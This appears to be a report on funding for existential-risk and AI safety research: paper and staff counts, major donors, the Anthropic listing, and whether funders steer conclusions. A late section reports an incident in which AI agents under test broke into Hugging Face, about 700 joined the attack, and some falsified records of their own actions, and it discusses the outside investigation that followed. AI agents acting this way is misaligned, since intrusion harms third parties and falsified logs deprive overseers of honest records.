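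Wider definitions produce much larger totals. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research around the world, lists 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety with an American author for 2019 to 2024 on its *AI safety* statistics page. ETO puts this at 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Authors in China contributed to 12% of the total, and their output grew by 365% over the period, compared with 66% for the United States. Few of the authors in China would appear in a count of existential risk research, where nearly all authors come from rich democracies. Even on this broad definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* described AI safety as a very small part of AI research at the end of 2023.

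*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff at organisations known to work on AI safety, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400. If the two figures are comparable, the workforce grew by about 40% a year. It is now more than 25 times the size of the Future of Humanity Institute at its peak.

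A count of organisations leaves out professors, students and company engineers who work on AI safety without belonging to a safety organisation. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found 9,634 people whose papers at twelve conferences since 2020 were about safety and not ethics. Their definition of safety is broader than the one in *Whose Safety?* and includes robustness and explainability. Only 1,233 of the 9,634 had written two or more papers in the collection, which is probably closer to the number of people with a lasting interest in the subject.

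Researchers without support from a known safety organisation or funder now write most AI safety papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found such support for 5 of the 9 safety papers it identified for 2019 and for 150 of 954, or about 16%, for 2026. A funder who looked only at dedicated organisations would now greatly overestimate how neglected AI safety is.

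Counting the people who study other existential risks is even harder. Very few institutions use either of the field's terms, as Sundaram and Mani point out, and many relevant researchers work in centres with broader aims.

### Gaps in the field and gaps in knowledge

Nuclear war has no cluster of its own in the map, although scientists have warned for 80 years that it could end civilisation. In the United Nations digital library, by contrast, nuclear war accounted for 69% of all mentions of existential hazards, according to a study cited by Jehn and colleagues. Physicists, climate scientists and security scholars have worked on the subject since long before the field existed, and they have their own terms and journals. In recent years they have simulated the climate after a nuclear war and used the results to model world food production.

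A funder who relied on the map would badly overestimate how neglected nuclear war is as a research topic. The map omits even some work by the field's own members. Jehn and several co-authors studied whether people could grow seaweed for food after a nuclear war, but their paper used neither search term, so it is missing from their own review.

The map contains almost nothing on asteroids and comets, but researchers have studied them for decades and found that a large impact is very unlikely any time soon. The small number of papers may reflect good earlier work. The review also found no documents that treat war between great powers as a global catastrophic risk, yet such wars are a standard subject in international relations.

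Researchers in these other disciplines do not always ask how bad things could get. An ecologist may know a great deal about why a forest or fishery collapses without considering whether several such collapses could bring down a civilisation. Jehn and colleagues found only a few isolated studies of that question and regard ecosystem collapse as the most surprising gap in the literature. Climate change gets far more attention, but only two documents in its cluster offered a definition of existential risk from climate change. One defined it as a threat to the survival and basic needs of anyone from a single person to all of humanity, and the other as warming of more than 5 °C.

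The topics that seem understudied everywhere mostly concern what happens after the initial disaster. Scientists can estimate how far temperatures would fall after a nuclear war or a huge eruption, but far fewer have studied how factories, power grids and trade would cope, or whether the survivors could rebuild. On the industrial effects of nuclear war, Jehn and colleagues point to a single recent study from the field's perspective. Research on emergency food is further along, though serious work began only in 2015. A group at the University of Helsinki also studies very large shocks to the food supply, so the field's small circle of authors has at least one outside team that could check their results.

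## How much have technology philanthropists given, and to whom?

Funding, like papers and staff, is a measure of how neglected a risk is. Much of the money for existential risk research has come from technology philanthropists, donors who made their fortunes by founding, investing in or working for technology companies. In the mid-2000s, a gift of $100,000 was big news for an organisation in the field. In August 2026, the largest funder committed $352 million to AI safety in one month.

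Announced sums can refer to money at different stages. A pledge is a donor's promise, which may name no recipient and have no legal force. A grant is a funder's commitment to a particular recipient, often over several years and sometimes with conditions. Spending is what the recipient has paid out for things like salaries and computers. The same dollar can appear in a pledge one year, a grant the next and salaries the year after, so anyone who adds up press releases will count some of the money more than once.

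### The first donors

Technology entrepreneurs were funding the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence before existential risk research had a name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who had made money from an internet business and paid for its first years. The institute set out to build smarter-than-human AI but soon turned to working out how to make such AI safe. In 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 of other people's donations. He eventually gave more than $1 million. The organisation is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

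Oxford received far more. James Martin gave the university over $100 million in all, but so little of it went to the Future of Humanity Institute that the total is a poor guide to what the field received.

Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers, has been a more regular donor. He supported MIRI, the Oxford institute and the two institutes he co-founded, and he also invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. Since 2019 much of his giving has gone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where several advisers evaluate applicants separately and a computer program combines their judgements into a proposed list of grants. Most of these grants are meant to reduce the risk from AI.

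Tallinn tied his minimum giving for 2020 to 2024 to the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. He promised to fund grants worth at least 20,000 times the lowest price of one ether in each year. For 2023 that meant:

20,000 × $1,190 = $23.8 million

He actually funded about $44 million in grants that year and $51 million in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million in 2025.

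### Musk, Moskovitz and Tuna

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research in January 2015, when the institute was less than a year old. About 300 teams applied. That July the institute awarded 37 of them about $7 million, around $1.2 million of it from Open Philanthropy. The average project received less than $200,000, enough to pay for a graduate student or a postdoctoral researcher for a few years. These grants look small now, but they gave many university computer scientists their first outside funding for AI safety work.

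Musk's support for OpenAI was larger and is harder to classify. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Pirate Wires (2026), an American technology publication, reports that a recent $160 million grant was about four times what Musk gave OpenAI while it was a non-profit, which implies that he gave around $40 million. Open Philanthropy added a $30 million grant in 2017. If these gifts count as AI safety funding, they were among the largest of the decade, but they also helped to build a company that many safety researchers now see as a source of the danger from AI.

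Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist, are the field's most important donors. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own and relies on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to find and assess grants. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through the foundation, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna. Much of the money went to global health, farm animals and other causes unrelated to existential risk.

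Open Philanthropy's grants before 2020 already covered several hazards, though very unequally:

| Recipient | Year | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 2017 | $16 million | Preparing for severe pandemics |
| Rutgers University and partners | 2017 | About $3 million | Modelling the climate and food supply after a nuclear war |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2018 | £13.4 million | General work on global catastrophic risks |
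| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | 2019 | $55 million | Research on AI and national security |

The Georgetown centre studies many questions about AI that have nothing to do with extinction, such as where China's computer scientists train. Whether its grant belongs in a total for existential risk depends on how one interprets the funder's motives. The same is true of many large grants.

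Coefficient Giving has since tried to attract other donors. Stanford PACS quotes Tuna as saying that Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from people other than her and Moskovitz in 2025, about a fifth of its giving that year.

### Buterin's coins and the FTX Future Fund

Donations from two cryptocurrency fortunes reached the field within a year of each other. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, had sent an enormous quantity of it, unasked, to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. He gave most of it away in May 2021. The Future of Life Institute's share was worth about $665 million on paper, more than 60 times Musk's gift to the institute six years earlier.

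The institute could not expect to turn that full figure into cash, because selling a large amount of a thinly traded currency pushes its price down. It also did not want to spend everything at once. Its first grants programme with Buterin's money, announced in July 2021, was worth $25 million over several years, less than 4% of the paper value. The programme paid for fellowships for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, among other things. In 2023 the institute also awarded about $4 million for research on the effects of nuclear war.

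MIRI had a similar experience on a smaller scale in 2021, when an anonymous donor gave it cryptocurrency worth $15.6 million but allowed it to spend no more than $2.5 million a year until 2024. A database of donations would list the whole sum under 2021.

The FTX Future Fund planned to spend much faster, giving away at least $100 million in 2022 and possibly as much as $1 billion. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and several colleagues set it up that February to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Staff ran an open call for proposals and let more than 100 outside people make grants on the fund's behalf. The fund had committed about $132 million through 262 grants and investments by the end of June, and about $160 million by September. AI safety, pandemic preparedness and effective altruism were among the main beneficiaries.

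FTX ran out of money in early November because it had secretly lent its customers' deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Some grantees had already hired people or left jobs. Others had received their money but no longer knew whether they could keep it, because American bankruptcy law lets an estate recover certain payments a company made before it failed.

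Several recipients returned money from FTX. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed many effective altruist projects, agreed to return about $26.8 million, all that it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a small AI safety organisation, returned $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited grantees who had lost FTX funding to apply for emergency support, and many came to depend on the field's older donors as a result.

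The $160 million therefore counts commitments, and the field received less than that. The exact amount is hard to establish because some grantees never received their grants, some spent them and some repaid them. The collapse also hurt people who had never taken FTX money, because Bankman-Fried had been the best-known effective altruist. According to Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, the scandal nearly discredited the movement.

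FTX's largest bet on AI was a $500 million investment in Anthropic in 2022. Its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

### Coefficient Giving's rapid growth

After 2022 the field depended more heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety, while the other funders that specialise in the subject gave roughly $150 million between them. Coefficient Giving's share was therefore about 70%, before allowing for some double counting. This dependence on one funder raises the question of whether donors shape what researchers study and conclude.

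Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) lets readers directly compare its two main programmes on catastrophic risk.

| Year | AI safety, security and building the field | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected for the year | Over $150 million by September |

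Funding for both programmes has more than doubled each year. AI received between five and six times as much as biosecurity in 2024 and 2025, and the ratio looks similar for 2026. AI has not displaced biosecurity, at least at this funder, but the gap between them has widened from $138 million to more than $800 million.

Resolution received the largest of the AI grants, $160 million. It is a non-profit that began work in June 2026 under Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute. It works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. It seeks theoretical reasons for trusting a system that are stronger than those tests alone can give, and plans to use existing AI models to do part of the research.

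Resolution says $108 million is firmly committed. The other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Resolution will also pass a little of the money on to other researchers, and a count of the field's funding could easily include that money twice. Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far, and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

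Other recent grants are unusually large by the field's past standards:

- Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, received $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million over two years.
- Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three years, more than twice what Coefficient gave it in the previous four.
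- The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who holds a Fields Medal, received an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved it 12 days after the first conversation.

More than half of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its staff say they are moving quickly because they think AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and because they expect other donors to follow with much more money and want organisations to be large enough to use it well.

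Money is growing much faster than the workforce. If the 1,100 or so people at AI safety organisations in 2025 have increased by 40%, as in recent years, there are now about 1,540:

$1 billion ÷ 1,540 people ≈ $650,000 per person

The same calculation for 2025 gives about $320,000. These figures don't measure salaries, because many of the grants last several years, some go to universities or companies that the staff count omits, and computing power is expensive. But they suggest that money is no longer the main limit on AI safety as a whole. Coefficient regards its own staff time as the main constraint, and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A funder considering giving another $10 million should ask who would do the work, and what they would otherwise be doing.

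### Why totals differ

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and prominent critic of what she regards as an "AI doom" industry, has tried to add up its funding. Fortune (2025) reported that she had traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited her work to argue that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. In October 2026 she put the total at $2.879 billion.

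Her subject is wider than existential risk research. The hundreds of groups she tracks include many that campaign for strict rules or a halt to advanced AI, which is not research even when the same donor funds both. Counting unspent money can also inflate a total. Coefficient's AI commitments for 2024 and 2025, plus the amount it expects to commit in 2026, come to about $1.5 billion. Adding Buterin's gift at its 2021 paper value would bring the sum to nearly $2.2 billion before counting other donors, though much of that money would still be unspent or conditional.

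Weiss-Blatt is a critic of the field, but the concentration of funding she describes is real, and Coefficient's own figures also show it. However, a cumulative total is less useful for judging how neglected a risk is than the amount that researchers working on it can spend each year.

All these totals leave out what AI companies spend on safety themselves. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its safety research in the business because the research has both public and commercial value. There is no agreed way to decide how much of an AI company's payroll to include in such totals.

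### Nuclear risk and government spending

Philanthropists have always given far less to nuclear risk than they now give to AI. Around 2020 they spent roughly $50 million a year on nuclear security worldwide, including work on terrorism and the spread of weapons as well as war between nuclear powers. The MacArthur Foundation, whose money came from insurance and property, supplied nearly half of this in some years. In 2021 it announced that it would stop funding the field, and it made its last grants in 2023. The annual total then fell towards $30 million.

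At those rates, Coefficient's AI commitments for August 2026 alone would have paid for all philanthropic work on nuclear security for 7 to 12 years. Nuclear work has traditionally relied on older fortunes. In 2001 Ted Turner, the founder of the television channel CNN, pledged $250 million over five years to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation working to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Technology philanthropists have filled only a small part of the gap that MacArthur left, for example through a nuclear fund at Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors.

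Including government spending changes the comparison. The US Department of Energy spends around $2.5 billion a year on keeping nuclear weapons and materials from spreading, about 50 times the philanthropic total at its height. NASA spends a few hundred million dollars a year on finding and deflecting asteroids. That is more than all private spending on nuclear war, although Ord considered asteroids one of the hazards least likely to destroy humanity. But governments do not necessarily fund the work that a private donor would choose. Officials responsible for a country's weapons, for example, have little reason to pay for research on whether it should have fewer.

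Public money for AI alignment is still modest. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a research fund of over £15 million in July 2025 (UK AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). New partners later joined, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives a total of £27 million. Divided equally among the first 60 projects, that would be £450,000 each. The fund is about a quarter of the size of Coefficient's grant to Resolution. The institute has other budgets, and other governments fund AI safety too, but private donors provide more money than governments in this area, while governments provide more for work on nuclear weapons and asteroids.

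### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the company sold 980 million of them at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Several of its founders and many employees have ties to effective altruism, so the listing could release more money for existential risk research than the field has received in its history.

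Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, sets out the main sources of charitable money and an estimate of their combined value. Recalculated at the listing price, the figures are roughly as follows:

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable for giving the money away |
| Shares that employees have pledged | $20 billion | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
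| Anthropic's matching gifts | $46 billion | Depend on employees' pledges |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Not binding; sale restrictions last up to a year |

The founders' pledge is the largest item and the least certain. In its filing with American regulators, Anthropic calls the promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The seven founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. Restrictions on selling their shares can last until November 2027, although they should be able to sell some after about six months.

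The Public Benefit Fund already holds a 5% stake in Anthropic. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. Anthropic owns the fund, whose legal form lets it do more than make grants to charities. Anthropic suggests using the fund for large donations to established non-profits and direct payments to particular groups of people, and its main example is helping workers harmed by AI. It promises no money to outside research on existential risk, and it rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

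Anthropic's employees may give sooner. About half take part in a scheme in which the company matches donated shares, three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. But they can give through donor-advised funds, which offer immediate tax relief, let donors choose the charities later, and have no legal deadline for paying the money out. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

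The values in the table also change every day. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $87.64 two trading days later. The founders' pledge covers about 1.35 billion shares, so that fall cut its value by nearly $13 billion, more than Coefficient Giving has given away since it began.

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) valued this stake at about $130 billion. Shares that a foundation owns are more secure than a founder's promise to give, but they are still not grants. The foundation planned to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, which include medical research, help for communities and safer AI.

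### How much could reach the field

The most widely repeated forecast is that AI fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, the result would be:

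$370 billion × 10% = $37 billion

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, rounded this figure up in an interview published in September (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He compared it to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would be less than a tenth of all American giving. The figure depends on both companies going public, as *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) stresses. It also depends on donors giving at twice the 5% a year that American law requires of private foundations. When Smith asked how large Coefficient might become, Berger said he had "basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals.

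Nobody knows how much of this money will go to existential risk research, and no survey or binding agreement gives good grounds for an estimate. If the forecast is right, a 1% share would give the field $400 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. A 10% share would give it $4 billion a year, about four times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

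These donors' early gifts have gone to varied causes. In July 2026 a group of AI workers gave $40 million to improve the lives of farm animals after an episode of a popular technology podcast (Fore, 2026, *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*). Coefficient has promised some of the future proceeds of its AI and biosecurity investments to malaria nets (Against Malaria Foundation, 2026, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*). It has also raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion. Even at Coefficient, AI safety accounts for only about half of the $2 billion it expects to give away this year.

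Past technology fortunes are a reason for caution too. Pollard quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks AI donors may act more urgently than their predecessors but finds that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their money. Kumar Garg, who runs an organisation that matches donors with scientific projects, adds that spending charitable money well is hard.

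A fall in AI share prices would reduce the wealth of many of the field's donors at once. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted said that an AI model had estimated 10%, and that their own guess would have been higher. An 80% fall from the listing price would reduce the founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed, since both invested early in Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna, however, have reportedly moved their stake into a non-profit.

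Another commenter in the same discussion suggested that such a crash might matter less than it seems, because it would probably mean that AI progress had slowed and safety work had become less urgent. That may be true for AI, but researchers who study pandemics and nuclear war increasingly depend on the same donors, and a fall in AI shares would not reduce those risks.

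## Do the funders shape what is studied and concluded?

Donors clearly influence which risks people study. It is harder to say whether they also influence what researchers conclude, and hardly anyone has tried to measure it. Donors can steer a field without asking anyone to falsify a result, by funding some questions and not others, hiring people who already agree with them, and leaving everyone else to guess which findings would make the next grant harder to win.

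### Topics and jobs

In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and published a guide to the work it wanted, with 21 research areas and about a hundred example projects. This gives computer scientists who need funding a reason to choose projects from the guide. Funders also start work that nobody has applied to do. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) describes recruiting people to found new organisations, and estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. If together they direct $1 billion a year, that is an average of $17 million to $33 million each.

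A topic can also be underfunded for reasons unrelated to its importance. Favaloro, who made grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its funding in this area, and that suitable people were hard to hire. He added that the funder had found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. The low spending therefore did not reflect a considered judgment about the value of technical research.

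The published literature shows less steering by funders than one might expect. Large donors began to favour AI after 2014, but Jehn and colleagues found that each main topic's share of existential risk papers has stayed fairly stable since 2010. However, their map of the literature leaves out most technical AI safety research, which received much of the money. Public funders, like technology philanthropists, can steer research. The Future of Humanity Institute's first big project was on human enhancement because the European Union was willing to fund it.

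Donors may influence research more through hiring than through the choice of topics, since they don't need to persuade people who already share their views. The community is also small. In an old forum discussion, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a manager of a fund for independent AI safety researchers expected to have a more formal conflict-of-interest policy by the next round. Someone in the same discussion said they would give money to people who wrote interesting comments on LessWrong, and was surprised that most of the fund's grantees had little or no online presence. This fund, at least, was therefore not just rewarding well-known forum members.

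People also move between funders, companies and the organisations that check the companies' work. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He was later hired by Anthropic, where his wife is president (Fortune, 2025). Ajeya Cotra went from Open Philanthropy to METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Such moves are common in small fields and don't imply misconduct, but they mean someone assessing a company may be judging a former colleague or a future employer.

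### Which critics get paid, and which keep quiet

Funders have sometimes paid for criticism of their own views. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded a total of $225,000 to six essays that might change its views on AI. One of the two top prizes went to three economists who argued from interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to a critic of the idea that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable while their good behaviour breaks down. Most of the other winners also argued for a lower estimate of the risk.

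This is good evidence that the funder would pay to hear that its estimates were too high. But the contest was about how likely certain events were or how soon they would happen, so people who think such probabilities are meaningless, or that a few rich donors should not set priorities for humanity, had little they could submit.

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Oxford institute, and Luke Kemp, then at the Cambridge one, made criticisms of that second kind in a 2021 paper. Cremer wrote that they had lost collaborators and mentors because of the paper, and that some colleagues had feared funders would stop supporting the two of them or their institutes. In 2023, about ten effective altruists published *Doing EA Better*, a long critique of the movement, under a collective pseudonym because they thought the critique might damage their careers.

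These accounts are evidence of fear, which is enough to cause self-censorship even if no donor would punish a critic. There is less evidence that donors do punish critics. Open Philanthropy funded the bibliometric review that Kemp wrote with Jehn and seven others, and the review cites his and Cremer's paper. One case proves little, however, and researchers who dropped a critical paper or left the field would not appear in any bibliography.

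### How a community decides what it knows

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues gave the fullest academic account of these pressures in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*. They argue that four activities support one another: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, take career advice from an organisation with the same donors, publish research on another forum and enter a contest whose judges belong to the same community. Donors fund each step, and at each one the student meets people who already take the risk seriously.

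Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the community has fused its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge, and that people should understand this culture before relying on those claims. Their account explains how a belief could spread faster than the evidence for it, but doesn't show that this happened, because much of the description would fit any young discipline. Behavioural economists, for example, also had enthusiastic donors, summer schools and prizes. Showing that AI safety is unusual would require comparing it with fields that have similar evidence and different funding.

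The pattern may also be weakening, because most AI safety papers now come from researchers without support from a known safety organisation or funder. These researchers may still have picked up the community's assumptions from its earlier work, but they don't depend directly on its donors.

### Two opposite accusations

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded an independent AI research institute after leaving Google in a dispute over a paper, thinks the ideology behind the money helps the AI industry. She and Émile Torres make this case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in the same 2024 issue of *First Monday*. The acronym stands for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics.

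Gebru and Torres argue that people with these beliefs want to build superintelligent machines to reach a utopia and also warn that the machines might kill everyone. Both messages present AI as the most important technology in history, which helps companies raise money. Meanwhile, they say, the companies escape responsibility for harms they already cause, such as exploiting workers and taking artists' work. Gebru and Torres want engineers to build testable systems for well-defined tasks.

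Donors who worried about extinction helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic in their early years, as this argument would suggest. But several of the same donors also pay for campaigns to restrict or halt advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to help the industry. The link to eugenics may explain some of the movement's ideas about a good future, but it has no bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control.

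Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Their experiments, published in 2025, involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about it without making them less worried about immediate harms. Politicians and funders might still behave differently because they have limited time and money.

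David Sacks, a venture capitalist, makes the opposite charge. He advised the White House on AI until March 2026. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that opposes him, says he then became co-chair of the president's science council. In November 2025 he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors for the public's distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, reports his main evidence, that 83% of people polled in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. Sacks attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

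The comparison does not support him. Stanford's *AI Index 2025*, which gives the same two percentages, also puts Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%, though donors have spent far less on AI campaigns in those countries. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage those risks.

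Sacks is right that donors pay for advocacy. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) makes his charge more strongly, describing a planned effort by campaign groups, charities and political committees to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. The article appeared in the *Stanford Review*, a student paper that Peter Thiel co-founded and Sacks once edited. Some of the money also goes to journalism. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that the Tarbell Center, a non-profit close to the AI safety movement, has pledged to spend that sum on AI reporting by the end of 2027. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that such coverage could raise concern about extinction, but not that it explains the public's much broader dislike of AI.

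Sacks had interests of his own. The *New York Times*, quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley Sacks Washington*, reported that he worked as a technology investor while influencing the government's technology policy. This does not show that he is wrong, just as the donors' investments do not show that the researchers they fund are wrong.

### Researchers who depend on AI share prices

Anthropic's stock market listing created a more ordinary conflict of interest. Many AI safety organisations hope for donations from its founders and employees, whose wealth consists largely of Anthropic shares. If one of these organisations persuaded a government to slow the company down, and Anthropic's value fell by a tenth from the listing price, the founders' charitable pledge would shrink by about $11 billion. Individual researchers are unlikely to make this calculation before writing a paper, but a director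 with salaries to pay might well hesitate to sign a call for a halt on the organisation's behalf.

Owning AI shares does not always keep people quiet. Dustin Moskovitz, the field's largest donor, says that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, according to a *New York Times* article that Jacobine (2026) reposted as *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. He used to attend Anthropic's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In early 2025 he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit so that they would not personally profit from selling it, but charities that receive the proceeds would still benefit from a higher share price. The couple's spokesman would not name the non-profit, so outsiders cannot check whether it funds people who study Anthropic.

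New donors have not yet solved the problem. Coefficient raised over $300 million from other donors in its first two years of advising them, but most of it went to global health, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. AI companies also pay for outside research directly. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million commitment to the British government's alignment fund, about a fifth of the fund's total.

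The OpenAI Foundation has an even closer tie to one company. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, a coalition of non-profits wants the foundation to diversify its investments in case AI valuations collapse. Diversifying would also reduce the conflict of interest, because a foundation that had sold its OpenAI shares would lose nothing when a grantee criticised OpenAI.

### Redwood Research and the Hugging Face investigation

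In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. Coefficient Giving helped start Redwood and still funds it.

METR’s *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no fee, but accepted free use of the company’s models worth about $400,000. They needed the models to work through more than a thousand extremely long transcripts left by the agents. According to Perrigo’s *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026), the investigators warned that this dependence could weaken their work.

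OpenAI chose the dates that the researchers could examine and excluded its own inquiry and its planned fixes. It could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The researchers also edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts. They say that, apart from the removals disclosed in the report, OpenAI took out nothing else important to their conclusions.

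In a footnote, the researchers add that they worried their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry affected their judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their substantive findings. Researchers rarely admit so openly that a relationship influenced their writing, and most readers of other company-assisted research cannot tell whether the same thing happened.

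Access to OpenAI gave the team a reason to be gentle, but Redwood's main funder is a favourite of executives at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which might have encouraged the team to be harsh. The published findings were embarrassing for OpenAI because they showed that about 700 agents joined the attack and that some worked out how to falsify records of their own actions. OpenAI also invited the team back twice and gave it more data after it complained of gaps. The arrangement evidently did not suppress the main facts, though a team with its own computers and no need for future access might have described them more harshly.

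Coefficient's Alexander Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He said that government institutes have struggled to keep staff and that companies should not regulate themselves. He also rejected the idea that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation". Stan, however, concludes from the same case that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. This warning applies more to the next few years than to Redwood's existing grant, since most of the money Coefficient has given away so far came from a Facebook fortune.

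### What the donors and their defenders reply

Coefficient's main defence is that it followed an argument for working on neglected problems. Ten years ago, AI risk seemed strange to most philanthropists. Berger told Smith that his organisation funded work on it because an unlikely event with enormous consequences deserved attention. He gives a similar reason for spending relatively little on American democracy, which already has many supporters.

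The timing supports him. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Open Philanthropy supported AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. A wish to protect shares in those companies therefore cannot explain its original interest. (Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center, which is close to the movement.) Public funders also came late. When the US National Science Foundation set up a programme on safe AI systems in 2023, Open Philanthropy helped to pay for it.

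A funder that enters a field because it is neglected should eventually leave, or at least stop increasing its spending so fast. Coefficient has instead rapidly increased its AI spending as others have entered the field. Its staff can reply that AI is advancing faster than they expected, so the problem has become more important even as it has become less neglected. That may be right, but the judgement of importance comes largely from the funder's own staff and from researchers they pay.

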